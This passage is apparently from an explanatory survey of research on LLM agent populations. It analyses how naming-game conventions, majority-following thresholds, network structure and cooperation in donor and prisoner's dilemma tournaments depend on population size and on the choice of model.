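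If these agents choose at first by tossing a coin, a population of 10 has about a 5% chance of starting with two or fewer As, which puts it on B's side of the line. For 100 agents, the chance of starting on that side is less than one in 100,000. Large populations of identical agents with empty memories therefore all start with almost the same share of As and settle on the same convention. This also suggests why thresholds vary so much, since a population that starts close to the line must be very large before chance can no longer move it to the other side.

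In calculations published with Flint and colleagues' preprint, both words were stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. For GPT-4o's "White" and "African", the eigenvalues were −0.62 and −0.92. If a few agents in a large population that says "White" switched to "African", they would soon switch back. Populations that start with empty memories never settle on "White", because they start in the basin of attraction of "African".

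### Llama populations that never agree

Large Llama 3.1 populations did not reach consensus on two word pairs, old/young and less/more. With less/more, both fixed points are unstable, so a population close to agreement on either word moves away from agreement, and both words stay in use. With old/young, one fixed point is unstable and the other is borderline, with an eigenvalue of almost exactly zero. Small populations can still agree on these words, because chance can bring all their members to the same word before the average movement reverses the shift.

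QwQ-32B populations showed the opposite pattern with husband/wife. A few small populations failed to agree, while larger ones reliably settled on the strong word. For this pair, the strong word is stable and the weak one is borderline, so a small population that came close to the weak word by chance could get stuck before fully agreeing on it. Whether larger populations agree less easily therefore depends on the model and the words, even when every agent sees only its own meetings.

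### Whether a fixed outcome is still a convention

*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that a shared pattern is a norm only if similar communities could have reached a different one. The paper proposes testing this by running a system many times from similar starting conditions. If every run produces the same pattern, that pattern is "social scaffolding": agents influence one another's behaviour, but the structure of their interaction allows only one result. For example, high-frequency trading firms have to be fast because their rivals are, and every such market ends up near the highest speed that technology allows.

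By this test, only naming-game populations below the threshold size have a norm. Larger populations don't have one even if the other word would also be stable, because the paper counts only alternatives that populations reach.

Population size changes what explains the outcome. If ten GPT-4o agents all say "African", luck is part of the reason, since 28% of such populations end on "White". With a thousand agents, the model's table and the agents' empty starting memories are enough to predict the result. This supports the view that training and prompts fix outcomes in advance, although the prediction requires the whole table rather than just the agents' first preferences. Flint and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the bias comes from the original training text, later training or the prompt.

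But the test doesn't distinguish between two situations. A slower trading market would not last, because the first firm to speed up would undo it. Some Llama 3.1 word pairs are similar, since only one of the two words is stable. With GPT-4o's "White" and "African", both words are stable, and agents say "African" because their partners do. Lewis's definition doesn't depend on how often a population would reach the alternative from a blank start, and Young still calls an equilibrium a convention when his theory predicts that it will prevail almost all the time.

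The test also depends on which starting conditions count as similar. The experimenter chooses to start the agents with empty memories, but agents that had already worked together elsewhere would start with a history. If enough of them were used to saying "White", even a very large population would settle on it.

Rare outcomes are also easy to miss in a small number of runs. Among 100 GPT-4o agents, 1.9% of populations end on "White", so in almost half of experiments with 40 such populations, "African" would win every time and the researcher would wrongly conclude that no other outcome was possible. Bin Tareaf likewise made too few runs with shuffled names to show whether those populations would ever settle on a different convention.

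A better description would state separately which patterns are stable and how often populations reach each of them from a stated starting point. Under that description, when a thousand GPT-4o agents all settle on "African", the result is a convention whose winner is predictable.

### Populations on networks

Flint and colleagues let every agent meet every other. Their rate equation depends on this, because multiplying xᵢ by xⱼ assumes that an agent's memory is independent of its partner's. Agents who keep meeting the same few neighbours develop a shared history, so their memories are no longer independent. Networked populations would show that size alone doesn't determine the outcome if they chose a different word from fully mixed populations of the same size, varied between runs at sizes where mixed populations don't, or kept several words in use.

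Passaro and colleagues tested the first two possibilities by putting the same stored policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network, and in 40 of those combinations the same word won most runs on all of them. The two exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. One was "she" and "he". When any agent could interact with any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with larger populations. But when each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000.

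Networks can also produce agreement where there was none. Fully mixed Llama 3.1 populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "old" or "young", but with four neighbours per agent they agreed in every run. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, the populations stopped agreeing again, so the effect came from repeated contact, not the number of neighbours. The same network barely helped with "less" and "more", where populations of 1,000 agents reached consensus in only 10% of runs and larger ones never did.

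Several conventions can coexist in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours, chose from ten letters. Most runs still had more than one letter in use after 400 meetings. The more clustered networks kept more letters than the others, even though their agents matched in about 90% of meetings. When agents had a memory of ten meetings, clustered networks settled after about 190 meetings and the others after about 615, but the clustered networks settled into local groups that used different letters.

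Similarly, agents that edit a wiki mostly copy the forms already on the page, according to *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026), so forms are consistent within each page but differ between pages. The agents' own habits mattered least for names invented on the wiki and more for capitalisation and number formats. A large population can therefore keep its variety if its members respond to local examples. The stored-policy simulations on networks did not show this variety for the 42 combinations, because all of those runs ended in consensus.

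### Populations of different models

Flint and colleagues also used only one model in each population. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family, usually with eight agents per model. They gave each model its own meaningless label and filled its agents' starting memories with that label. In all seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the strongest model's label won most often, but not always.

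They explain this with a rate equation in which a label spreads faster the more agents already use it and the more strongly that label's model repeats the majority label in its own memory. They estimated this strength at 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only these two models compete, the equation predicts that their labels are evenly matched when share of agents times strength is the same for both. In a large population, the smaller model's label should therefore win if it starts with more than about 58% of the agents and lose if it starts with fewer.

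Populations of 24 are too small to test that prediction because many runs still depend on chance. A test would need thousands of agents and a range of model mixtures. If runs with the same mixture still settled on different conventions, mixing models would have restored the variation in outcomes that large single-model populations lose. If the winning convention changed only when the mixture crossed the predicted threshold, the outcome would be as predictable as in large single-model populations, and the choice of mixture would determine it.

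## Whether large groups can reach agreement at all

Large populations usually reach agreement in the naming game, where each agent deals with one partner at a time, and population size mainly affects which word wins. When agents have to take in everyone's choice at once, agreement gets harder as the population grows, and some models stop reaching it at a few dozen agents.

### Following a majority for no reward

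Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia posted the main study of this limit in 2024 and published it in *Science Advances* in 2026. Half of their agents start with one option, k, and half with another, z. At each step, a program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of every other agent's current choice, and asks which option it wants to support. The answer replaces the agent's old choice. The agent has no memory, so it doesn't know its own current choice when it answers.

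The agents score no points, so they are coordinating without a game's incentives, and the concept of equilibrium doesn't apply. If they all end up with option k because the others chose it, k is still a convention in the loose sense.

Models prefer some labels to others, and strongly prefer "yes" to "no". The researchers therefore labelled the two options k and z, and swapped the labels at random between steps so that any remaining preference would help each side equally often. A shared preference for one label therefore could not speed up agreement, as it did in some of Bin Tareaf's populations.

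Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that most of the ten models tested tended to adopt the more popular option without being told to in the prompt.

### Two thresholds

Let m be the average opinion, which is the number of agents choosing k minus the number choosing z, divided by N. It is 0 when the population is evenly split, 0.2 when the split is 60 to 40, and 1 when everyone chooses k. The chance that an agent picks k is then

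P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it is shown. An agent with β = 0 is equally likely to choose either side. If the split is 60–40, an agent joins the larger side 60% of the time when β is 1, 69% when it is 2, and 77% when it is 3.

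If every agent picks k with probability P(m), the average opinion moves towards 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). With time measured so that each agent chooses once per unit on average,

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

The population therefore settles where m = tanh(βm). An even split, m = 0, is always a solution. Near m = 0, tanh(βm) is about βm, so m changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m. If β is below 1, a small lead shrinks and the population stays divided, but if β is above 1, the lead grows until the curve flattens and m reaches a second solution. Physicists use the same equation to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

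The second solution is a lasting majority, not full agreement. Even when all the others choose k, an agent picks z with probability ½(1 − tanh β), or roughly e^(−2β). A population of N agents therefore contains about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one only if N < e^(2β), or equivalently β > (ln N)/2.

When β is above this second threshold, ordinary fluctuations soon remove the last dissenter, and the time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of N. Below the threshold, full agreement requires several dissenters to change sides by chance at nearly the same moment. The expected wait grows exponentially with N, so in practice full agreement never happens.

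| Majority force (β) | Average opinion settles at | Dissenters among 1,000 agents | Largest population expected to agree fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 71 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 27 | 45 |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | 7 | 150 |
| 3.45 | 0.998 | 1 | 1,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide. De Marzo and colleagues derive the threshold as the point where the average opinion is one standard deviation short of 1. This gives (ln 2N)/2, which they simplify to (ln N)/2. Keeping the 2 inside the logarithm would halve every size in the column.

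### Where the limits fall

A model's β is not the same at every population size. It falls as the list gets longer, while the β needed for full agreement rises. The critical group size is the value of N at which the two meet. (Every agent sees every other, so "group" here means the whole population.)

Öz gives critical sizes of around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o, and 1,000 or possibly more for GPT-4 Turbo. The formula gives β values of about 1.7, 2.2 and 3.5 at those sizes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in populations of 1,000, the largest tested, so the experiment found no limit for them. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024.

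The university's AlphaGalileo press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain social relationships. It concludes that language models are much better than people at reaching a shared solution. That doesn't follow, because the agents had no relationships to maintain. Öz adds that Dunbar's number is disputed and that people coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals. A fair comparison would be to show volunteers the same list of choices, again without a reward, and measure their β.

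### Reading a long list

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (July 2026), Igor Itkin argues that the limit comes from how well a model reads the list. If β stayed above 1 at every group size, the equation would always have a solution with a lasting majority, so a limit can appear only if β falls with N. A 60–40 split has the same proportions in a list of 10 as in a list of 1,000, so a model that read the list perfectly would respond to both the same way. Models that read imperfectly become worse at detecting a narrow majority as the list gets longer.

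Itkin estimated β for six models using the original prompt:

| Model | How β changes with N | Itkin's critical size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | stays at the maximum | none |
| DeepSeek-chat | stays near 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | falls | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | falls | about 900 |

Itkin then added a tally of the two options to the prompt. GPT-4o's β stopped falling, so its limit disappeared, while DeepSeek's β did not change.

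This is good evidence that the long list causes GPT-4o's decline, but GPT-4o still seems able to read the list. When Itkin asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o's performance did not get worse as N grew. De Marzo and colleagues had run a similar check, asking models for the most frequent letter in a sequence where each letter's share was between 40 and 60%. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the majority in populations as small as 20. De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the social wording of the main prompt matters as well as the models' ability to count.

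The two sets of results are consistent if GPT-4o can identify a narrow majority when asked to, but often doesn't when asked which side to support. The tally gives it the count and may also suggest that the count matters. It also makes the prompt one sentence longer, and Itkin did not test the effect of that separately. Instructing the model to count before choosing, without supplying a tally, would show whether it needs the count itself or only the suggestion that the count matters.

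DeepSeek, by contrast, still had a β of 1.9 when given the exact numbers, so difficulty with reading can't be what limits it. It can tell which side is larger but sometimes picks the smaller one.

### Two meanings of "no limit"

Itkin places the critical size where β falls to 1 and says that De Marzo and colleagues do the same, but they place it where β falls to (ln N)/2. In any population of more than seven agents, (ln N)/2 is greater than 1, so a falling β reaches their limit first. The two sets of sizes are therefore not comparable. GPT-4o's limits of 80 and 900 could both be right if the last dissenters start to persist at about 80 agents and the majority disappears at about 900.

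For DeepSeek, the limit on group size depends heavily on the criterion for agreement. With β fixed at 1.9, a majority lasts at any size, so Itkin lists no limit. The average opinion settles near 0.95, which means about 97% of agents are on the same side. But full agreement is expected only up to about 45 agents. In a population of 1,000, the chance that all of them agree at a given moment is less than one in a billion.

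The finding of no limit is more secure for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. If β stayed as high as 7, more than a million agents could agree fully. A β of 7 is hard to tell from a much larger one, but the difference would not matter for any population researchers are likely to simulate.

Itkin's figures for the original study also differ from the published ones. Itkin gives the critical size for Llama 3 70B as about 50 instead of 30, lists GPT-4o's as unreported, and says the more capable models have only lower bounds. Itkin cites the preprint, and the journal article came out the following month, so the numbers may have changed between versions.

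Itkin also reports that models follow a 75-to-25 majority every time, at every population size, which raises a problem for both criteria. If β had fallen to 1, then according to the formula they would follow it only 73% of the time. In long lists, one value of β may therefore not describe a model's response to both narrow and wide majorities. A large population that starts with a clear majority might reach full agreement even though an evenly split one of the same size would not.

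### When the options aren't neutral

De Marzo and colleagues removed bias on purpose, but most real choices aren't between k and z. Their follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, adds a bias term, h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

An agent with h = 0.2 responds to an evenly split population as an unbiased agent would to a 60–40 majority for the first option. The study fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mainly in populations of 50.

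A bias h towards one option makes it easier for the group to agree on that option. When everyone already supports it, the chance that a given agent dissents is about e^(−2β(1 + h)). With β = 1.9, increasing h from 0 to 0.2 raises the largest population expected to agree fully from about 45 to about 95.

A population can also stay agreed on the option that its members are biased against. This is possible if β is above 1 and the size of the bias is less than

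√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.24 when β is 1.9 and 0.43 when β is 3, so agents that conform more can hold on to an option they like less. Gemma 3 27B was within the limit for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for about 60%, and GPT-5 Mini for about 30%.

In one example, 50 Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always moved to gender self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex classification, almost every run ended with it. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the bias towards renewable energy was too strong for an initial majority to overcome, and every run ended with renewable energy.

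### Who sees whom

In the studies discussed so far, every agent saw every other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (June 2026), the naming-game study of 16 Gemini agents, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead connected the agents in eight different networks. They gave the agents memories of two, five or ten meetings and ran each combination 18 times. Four of the networks were clustered, with separate neighbourhoods joined by a few bridging agents. The other four had short paths between any two agents.

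| Memory | Network | Meetings until settled | Final meetings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Short paths | 419 | 99.6% |
| 2 | Clustered | 926 | 94.2% |
| 10 | Short paths | 615 | 85.2% |
| 10 | Clustered | 190 | 89.1% |

A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if three or four letters remained. Groups did best at reaching a single letter when agents had short memories and the paths between them were short.

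Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents mostly chose the letter their partners had recently used most, and were less inclined to repeat the one that had earned them the most points. An agent that remembers ten meetings therefore keeps responding to letters its partners have stopped using, which slows agreement when letters reach it from all over the network. In a clustered neighbourhood, the same few partners keep repeating the same letter, so a longer memory strengthens the local habit. Bridging agents did worst because their partners on different sides used different letters, and a long memory made this problem worse.

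Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini made the same choice as Gemini in about 95% of 240 sampled decisions, so the rule isn't peculiar to one model. But the researchers did not run whole populations of Claude or GPT-4o mini agents, and in a game with 1,600 meetings a 5% difference could add up.

Bias also affects whether the network matters. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert started 80% of agents with one answer and 20% with the other, on ten different networks. When the majority said "No", every run on every network ended in agreement. When the majority said "Yes", agreement was difficult, and on several networks no run reached it. "No" was more persuasive here, but De Marzo and colleagues' agents preferred "yes", so the direction of a bias can change with the prompt.

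With a strong enough bias, the network may have almost no effect. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied how agents revise their confidence in factual claims after hearing from another agent. He tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, fitted a rule to each model's responses, and ran the rules in simulated populations of 10,000. The network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the population's final average confidence. In populations of 12 live agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

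The title overstates the evidence, which concerns average confidence in claims that are true, false or unsettled. The models tended to drift towards or away from a claim whatever they heard, so agents in separate parts of a network drifted the same way and ended with similar views. Agents choosing between meaningless letters have no such drift, so their choices depend on their neighbours. A shared drift makes agreement easy to reach, but that agreement is not evidence that the agents are right. Dhayalkar found that populations of four of the eight models became confident that false claims were true.

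### Agreeing by discussion

Agents might agree more often if they could discuss the choice and knew that they were supposed to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and told the group to settle on one number. The agents had no stake in which number won. In every round, all agents proposed a number and explained it to everyone else, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop while all agents held the same number, and that number was one of the starting ones. It failed if 50 rounds passed without a decision.

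Without any hostile agents, only 41.6% of the 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failed runs timed out rather than ending with the wrong number.

Suspicion of other agents caused some of the failures. Half of the prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. Removing the warning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved the time it needed.

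These agents had a harder task than choosing between k and z. Their starting numbers were mostly different, so there was often no majority to follow at first. A simple rule, such as taking the lowest number, would have produced agreement in one round, but only if every agent had chosen the same rule. Unanimity is also harder for larger groups to reach. In a hypothetical case where each agent independently adopts the leading number 97% of the time, all the agents in a group of four would do so in 89% of rounds, but all the agents in a group of 16 would do so in only 61%.

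Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and 16 agents is not a large group. The decline from 4 to 16 agents is evidence about these two models, and a stronger model might show almost no decline over the same range.

### Why size helps in one design and hurts in another

In the naming-game simulations of Flint and colleagues, larger populations agreed more predictably, and most of them agreed completely. Their results may differ from those of De Marzo and colleagues because the two studies were designed differently in several ways.

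One difference is how much each agent has to read. A naming-game agent sees its last five meetings whether the population is 10 or 10,000. An agent that sees everyone has to read a list that grows with N, and for some models β falls as a result.

Agents may also differ in how often they dissent from a settled choice. For most word pairs, a naming-game agent that remembers only one word almost always repeats it, so adding agents adds hardly any dissenters. If each agent instead has a fixed chance of dissenting, the number of dissenters grows in proportion to the number of agents. The naming game also penalises mismatches, which gives agents a reason not to dissent.

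Part of the contrast comes from how researchers define agreement. In some of their tests, Ashery and colleagues and Bin Tareaf counted a population as agreeing if agents matched in at least 95% of recent meetings. If β is 2, two agents picked at random will match about 96% of the time at any population size, so even a million agents would pass. If the standard were full agreement, the largest population that could pass would be about 55 agents.

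An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the model and the options the same and changing one feature at a time. Populations of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 agents would choose between k and z under four conditions:

1. Each agent sees the full list, as in the original.
2. Each agent sees a random 20 of the other agents' choices.
3. Each agent sees only the tally.
4. Each agent sees the full list and earns points for matching a randomly chosen agent.

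If long lists prevent agreement, β should fall with N in the first condition but not in the second or third. If agents have a fixed chance of dissenting, β should stay level in all of them, and groups larger than about e^(2β) agents should still fail to reach full agreement. If the missing reward causes dissent, the fourth condition should reduce it even though the list is just as long.

Researchers also have to measure the chance of dissent directly, by showing an agent a population in which everyone else already agrees. Estimating it from evenly matched lists relies on the formula in the range where it is least certain. In a population of 1,000, a dissent rate of one in a thousand is enough to matter, and measuring it by repeatedly asking the model would take several thousand answers. Where a model's output probabilities are available, researchers could read the rate from a single answer,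 much as Flint and colleagues did to build their stored policies.

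## How much the choice of model changes the outcome

Populations of Llama 3 70B agents stop reaching full agreement at around 30 agents, while populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reach it at 1,000. Populations of different models also settle on different words and contribute different amounts to a public good. Studies of different models often use different games and prompts too, so the cleanest evidence comes from comparing populations that differ only in the model.

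### The donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 12 agents 10 units each and paired them at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much to give up, and the other received twice that amount. Agents swapped roles every round and never met the same partner again, so no agent could repay a gift directly. Giving benefited a donor only if later donors rewarded it. So that they could do this, donors saw what share the recipient had last given away, what share the partner in that exchange had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

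After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. All agents in a population used the same model.

Average final resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Because gifts compound, small differences in generosity produce large differences in resources. Agents finish with an average of about 390 units if every donor gives half of its units, about 930 if every donor gives 60%, and 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

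Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave 44% and 47% in those runs, compared with 50 to 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if a population starts out generous enough. The evidence for this is thin, because the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting donations one time in ten by chance. The same model produced both outcomes under the same prompt, so one run per model is not enough to compare models.

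In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude populations became richer on average and Gemini populations much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14.3% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.7%, and Claude agents in 0.06%. Punishment that rare can hardly have raised Claude's results by itself, so the gain must have come from the threat of punishment, the changed prompt or luck.

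### Tournaments between written strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had models write their strategies in advance, as in the later simulation with 512 users. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts:

- The direct prompt described the game.
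- The story prompt disguised it, for instance as a negotiation over trade rules, and explained the game only after the model had written a general plan.
- The revision prompt asked the model to criticise its direct strategy and rewrite it.

Each simulated population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. An agent drew a new strategy matching its attitude for every match of 1,000 rounds. Once every agent had played every other, the simulation picked one agent with probability proportional to its total payoff and replaced another, chosen at random, with a copy of it. The simulation repeated this procedure, called a Moran process, until all 12 agents had the same attitude. If all three attitudes earned equal payoffs, a population that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents would become entirely aggressive in 67% of runs.

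The payoffs show when aggression has an advantage. Under the direct prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive agents earned 1.81 points a round against one another, 2.09 against cooperative agents and 2.26 against neutral ones. Cooperative agents earned 1.55 against aggressive agents and about 3 against the rest. In the population with eight aggressive agents, the average payoffs from an agent's 11 matches therefore add up to:

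- 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.4 for an aggressive agent;
- 8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.4 for a cooperative agent.

Neither had an advantage at the start, and 66% of runs ended with all agents aggressive, almost exactly the starting share.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the tournaments with four newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the direct prompt, the same sums come to 14.5 for an aggressive agent and 24.1 for a cooperative one. The simulation was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to copy the cooperative agent, and only 12% of runs ended in aggression. A second study, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026), added models from four Chinese laboratories. The table gives the percentage of runs that became entirely aggressive after starting with eight aggressive agents:

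| Model | Direct | Story | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 | 48 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 36 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17 | 57 | 38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45 | 70 | 55 |

The figures for the two older models come from 100 runs each, and those for the others from 500. Aggression exceeded its starting share in only one case, GLM-5.1 with the story prompt. When populations started with four agents of each attitude, aggression won at most 27% of runs with any newer model, below the 33% expected if the attitudes were equally good.

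Zúñiga Bolívar also counts how often the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the other two. It did so in ten of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and in six of 12 with the Chinese models. This count is not very informative, because cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperate with each other in almost every round, so it hardly matters which of them wins. It also changes easily. When a different model turned a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the count rose from six to nine, while the percentage of aggressive outcomes changed by at most four points.

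The title *Not a Monolith* refers to the differences between Chinese laboratories. With an even start and the direct prompt, aggression won between 1% (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs with the Chinese models. The four newer Western models ranged from 2% to 14%, and both groups averaged 5%. If these models are typical, a model's country of origin is of little help in predicting how its strategies will compete.

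The study describes Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggressive takeover, but for Qwen this depends on error-free play. Without errors, 19% of Qwen's direct-prompt populations with an aggressive majority became entirely aggressive. When the simulation reversed each move with a probability of 10%, that share rose to 77%, the highest of the four models for that prompt. Kimi's share rose from 17% to 59%.

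The harm done by a population of "aggressive" agents also varies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents earned 1.00 a round against one another under the direct prompt, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After revision they earned 2.43, because the rewritten strategies cooperated far more. If the other attitudes earn about 3, the average final payoff across all runs is about 2.8 with the direct prompt and 2.7 with revision, even though aggression won 12% of runs with the direct prompt and 59% with revision.

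### Whether rankings carry over to other games

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both the donor game and the prisoner's dilemma tournament. Claude was clearly more cooperative in the donor game. In the tournament, it resisted aggression much better under the direct prompt. But under the other two prompts, the models differed by at most six points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs.

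GPT-5.4 Mini's position changes more sharply. It had the lowest average rate of aggressive takeover among the four newer Western models in the tournaments, but in the 512-user simulation, its Selfish strategies spread to 65% of users when groups of 64 played the public goods game. The studies also differed in their instructions ("aggressive" in one and "selfish" in the other) and in the number of players, so the game may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who chose GPT-5.4 Mini for its record in two-player games could get a poor result in large groups.

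Zúñiga Bolívar sees a consistent difference between companies, with Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative, and cites *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* as independent support. That study found that Gemini agents cooperated less than OpenAI agents in every tournament that included both. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reliably contributed their fair share in the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than GPT-4o in the donor game. Each company's models vary in size and generation, and none of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. Huynh and colleagues tested some of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but chose ones that a business might use to run many agents at once.

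### Several models in one population

Tests of one model at a time can't show how it will fare against others. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, most tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten fixed rules, such as copying the other player's last move. Both models received the same prompt and chose each move during play. Players with higher scores gained copies over five phases.

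The chance that a match would end after any given round was 10, 25 or 75%, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With the payoffs used here, permanent punishment can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% and 77% of moves in the two longer games, which were above this threshold, and in 2% in the shortest, which was below it. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of moves in the same three games. In the shortest game, GPT-4o mini's copies had disappeared by the third phase, and Gemini had gone from 2 players to 16 by the fifth.

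In a gentler mixture, four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini played alongside a Bayesian program and a random player, with a 10% chance that the game would end after each round. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini ended with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Each tournament ran only once, so differences of one or two copies may be luck. The collapse of GPT-4o mini in the shortest game is more convincing because its cooperation rate was so far from Gemini's.

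The largest experiment to mix models is the 1,500-agent guessing game of Pan and colleagues. Llama agents first guessed around 33 and Mistral agents 0. Qwen agents won most often in the first and fifth rounds, and Mistral agents in the second to fourth. Agents of all three models moved towards the previous winning number, and about 60% of agents guessed below it. The large initial differences between models almost vanished because all the agents were reacting to the same public number.

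A social dilemma has no such pull. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 collective-risk games with two models at a table, covering all ten pairs of their five models and every split of the six seats. They also proved that, of any two players at a table, the one who contributes less always has the higher expected payoff. The gap equals the difference in contributions if the group meets its target, and (1 − p) times that difference if it fails, where p is the risk of losing everything. When models are mixed, the more generous one can therefore earn less than the other even when all six players do badly, a disadvantage that games with only one model don't reveal.

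Models can also behave very differently from each other within a mixed population. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), small open models played social dilemmas on shared networks, where Mistral cooperated 94 to 100% of the time and Phi-3 28 to 37%. Neither of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies mixed models within a population.

### When a few models advise everyone

If thousands of people take advice from the same few models, the models may in effect be making the strategic decisions. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a few providers of advice, such as language models, each guide a share of a very large population. Clients meet at random and follow their provider's recommendation, without knowing who advised the other players. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

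Suppose two clients play a prisoner's dilemma in which each loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that client loses nothing and the other loses 5. Provider 1 advises 90% of clients and provider 2 advises 10%. The only equilibrium between the providers is for the first to recommend cooperation and the second to recommend defection. The average payoffs are:

- 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3 for provider 1's clients;
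- 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 for provider 2's clients.

Provider 1 would not gain by recommending defection, because its clients mostly meet one another and would lose 4 each. With these payoffs, a provider with more than two thirds of the clients should recommend cooperation whatever the other provider does. The small provider can exploit this, so being large is a disadvantage here, though it is an advantage in a game that rewards the majority choice.

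Shared advice changes the possible outcomes of a single round only if some provider advises more than one side of an interaction. If one provider advised only buyers and another only sellers, neither would bear the harm its clients did to the other side, and the equilibria would be the same as without providers.

Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for providers in repeated play. If the providers are patient enough, they have strategies that come as close as desired to any set of average payoffs that they could jointly produce and that gives each provider more than the others could force it down to. No provider can gain more than a small amount, ε, by deviating from these strategies. The achievable payoffs include those from cooperation between two providers in the prisoner's dilemma.

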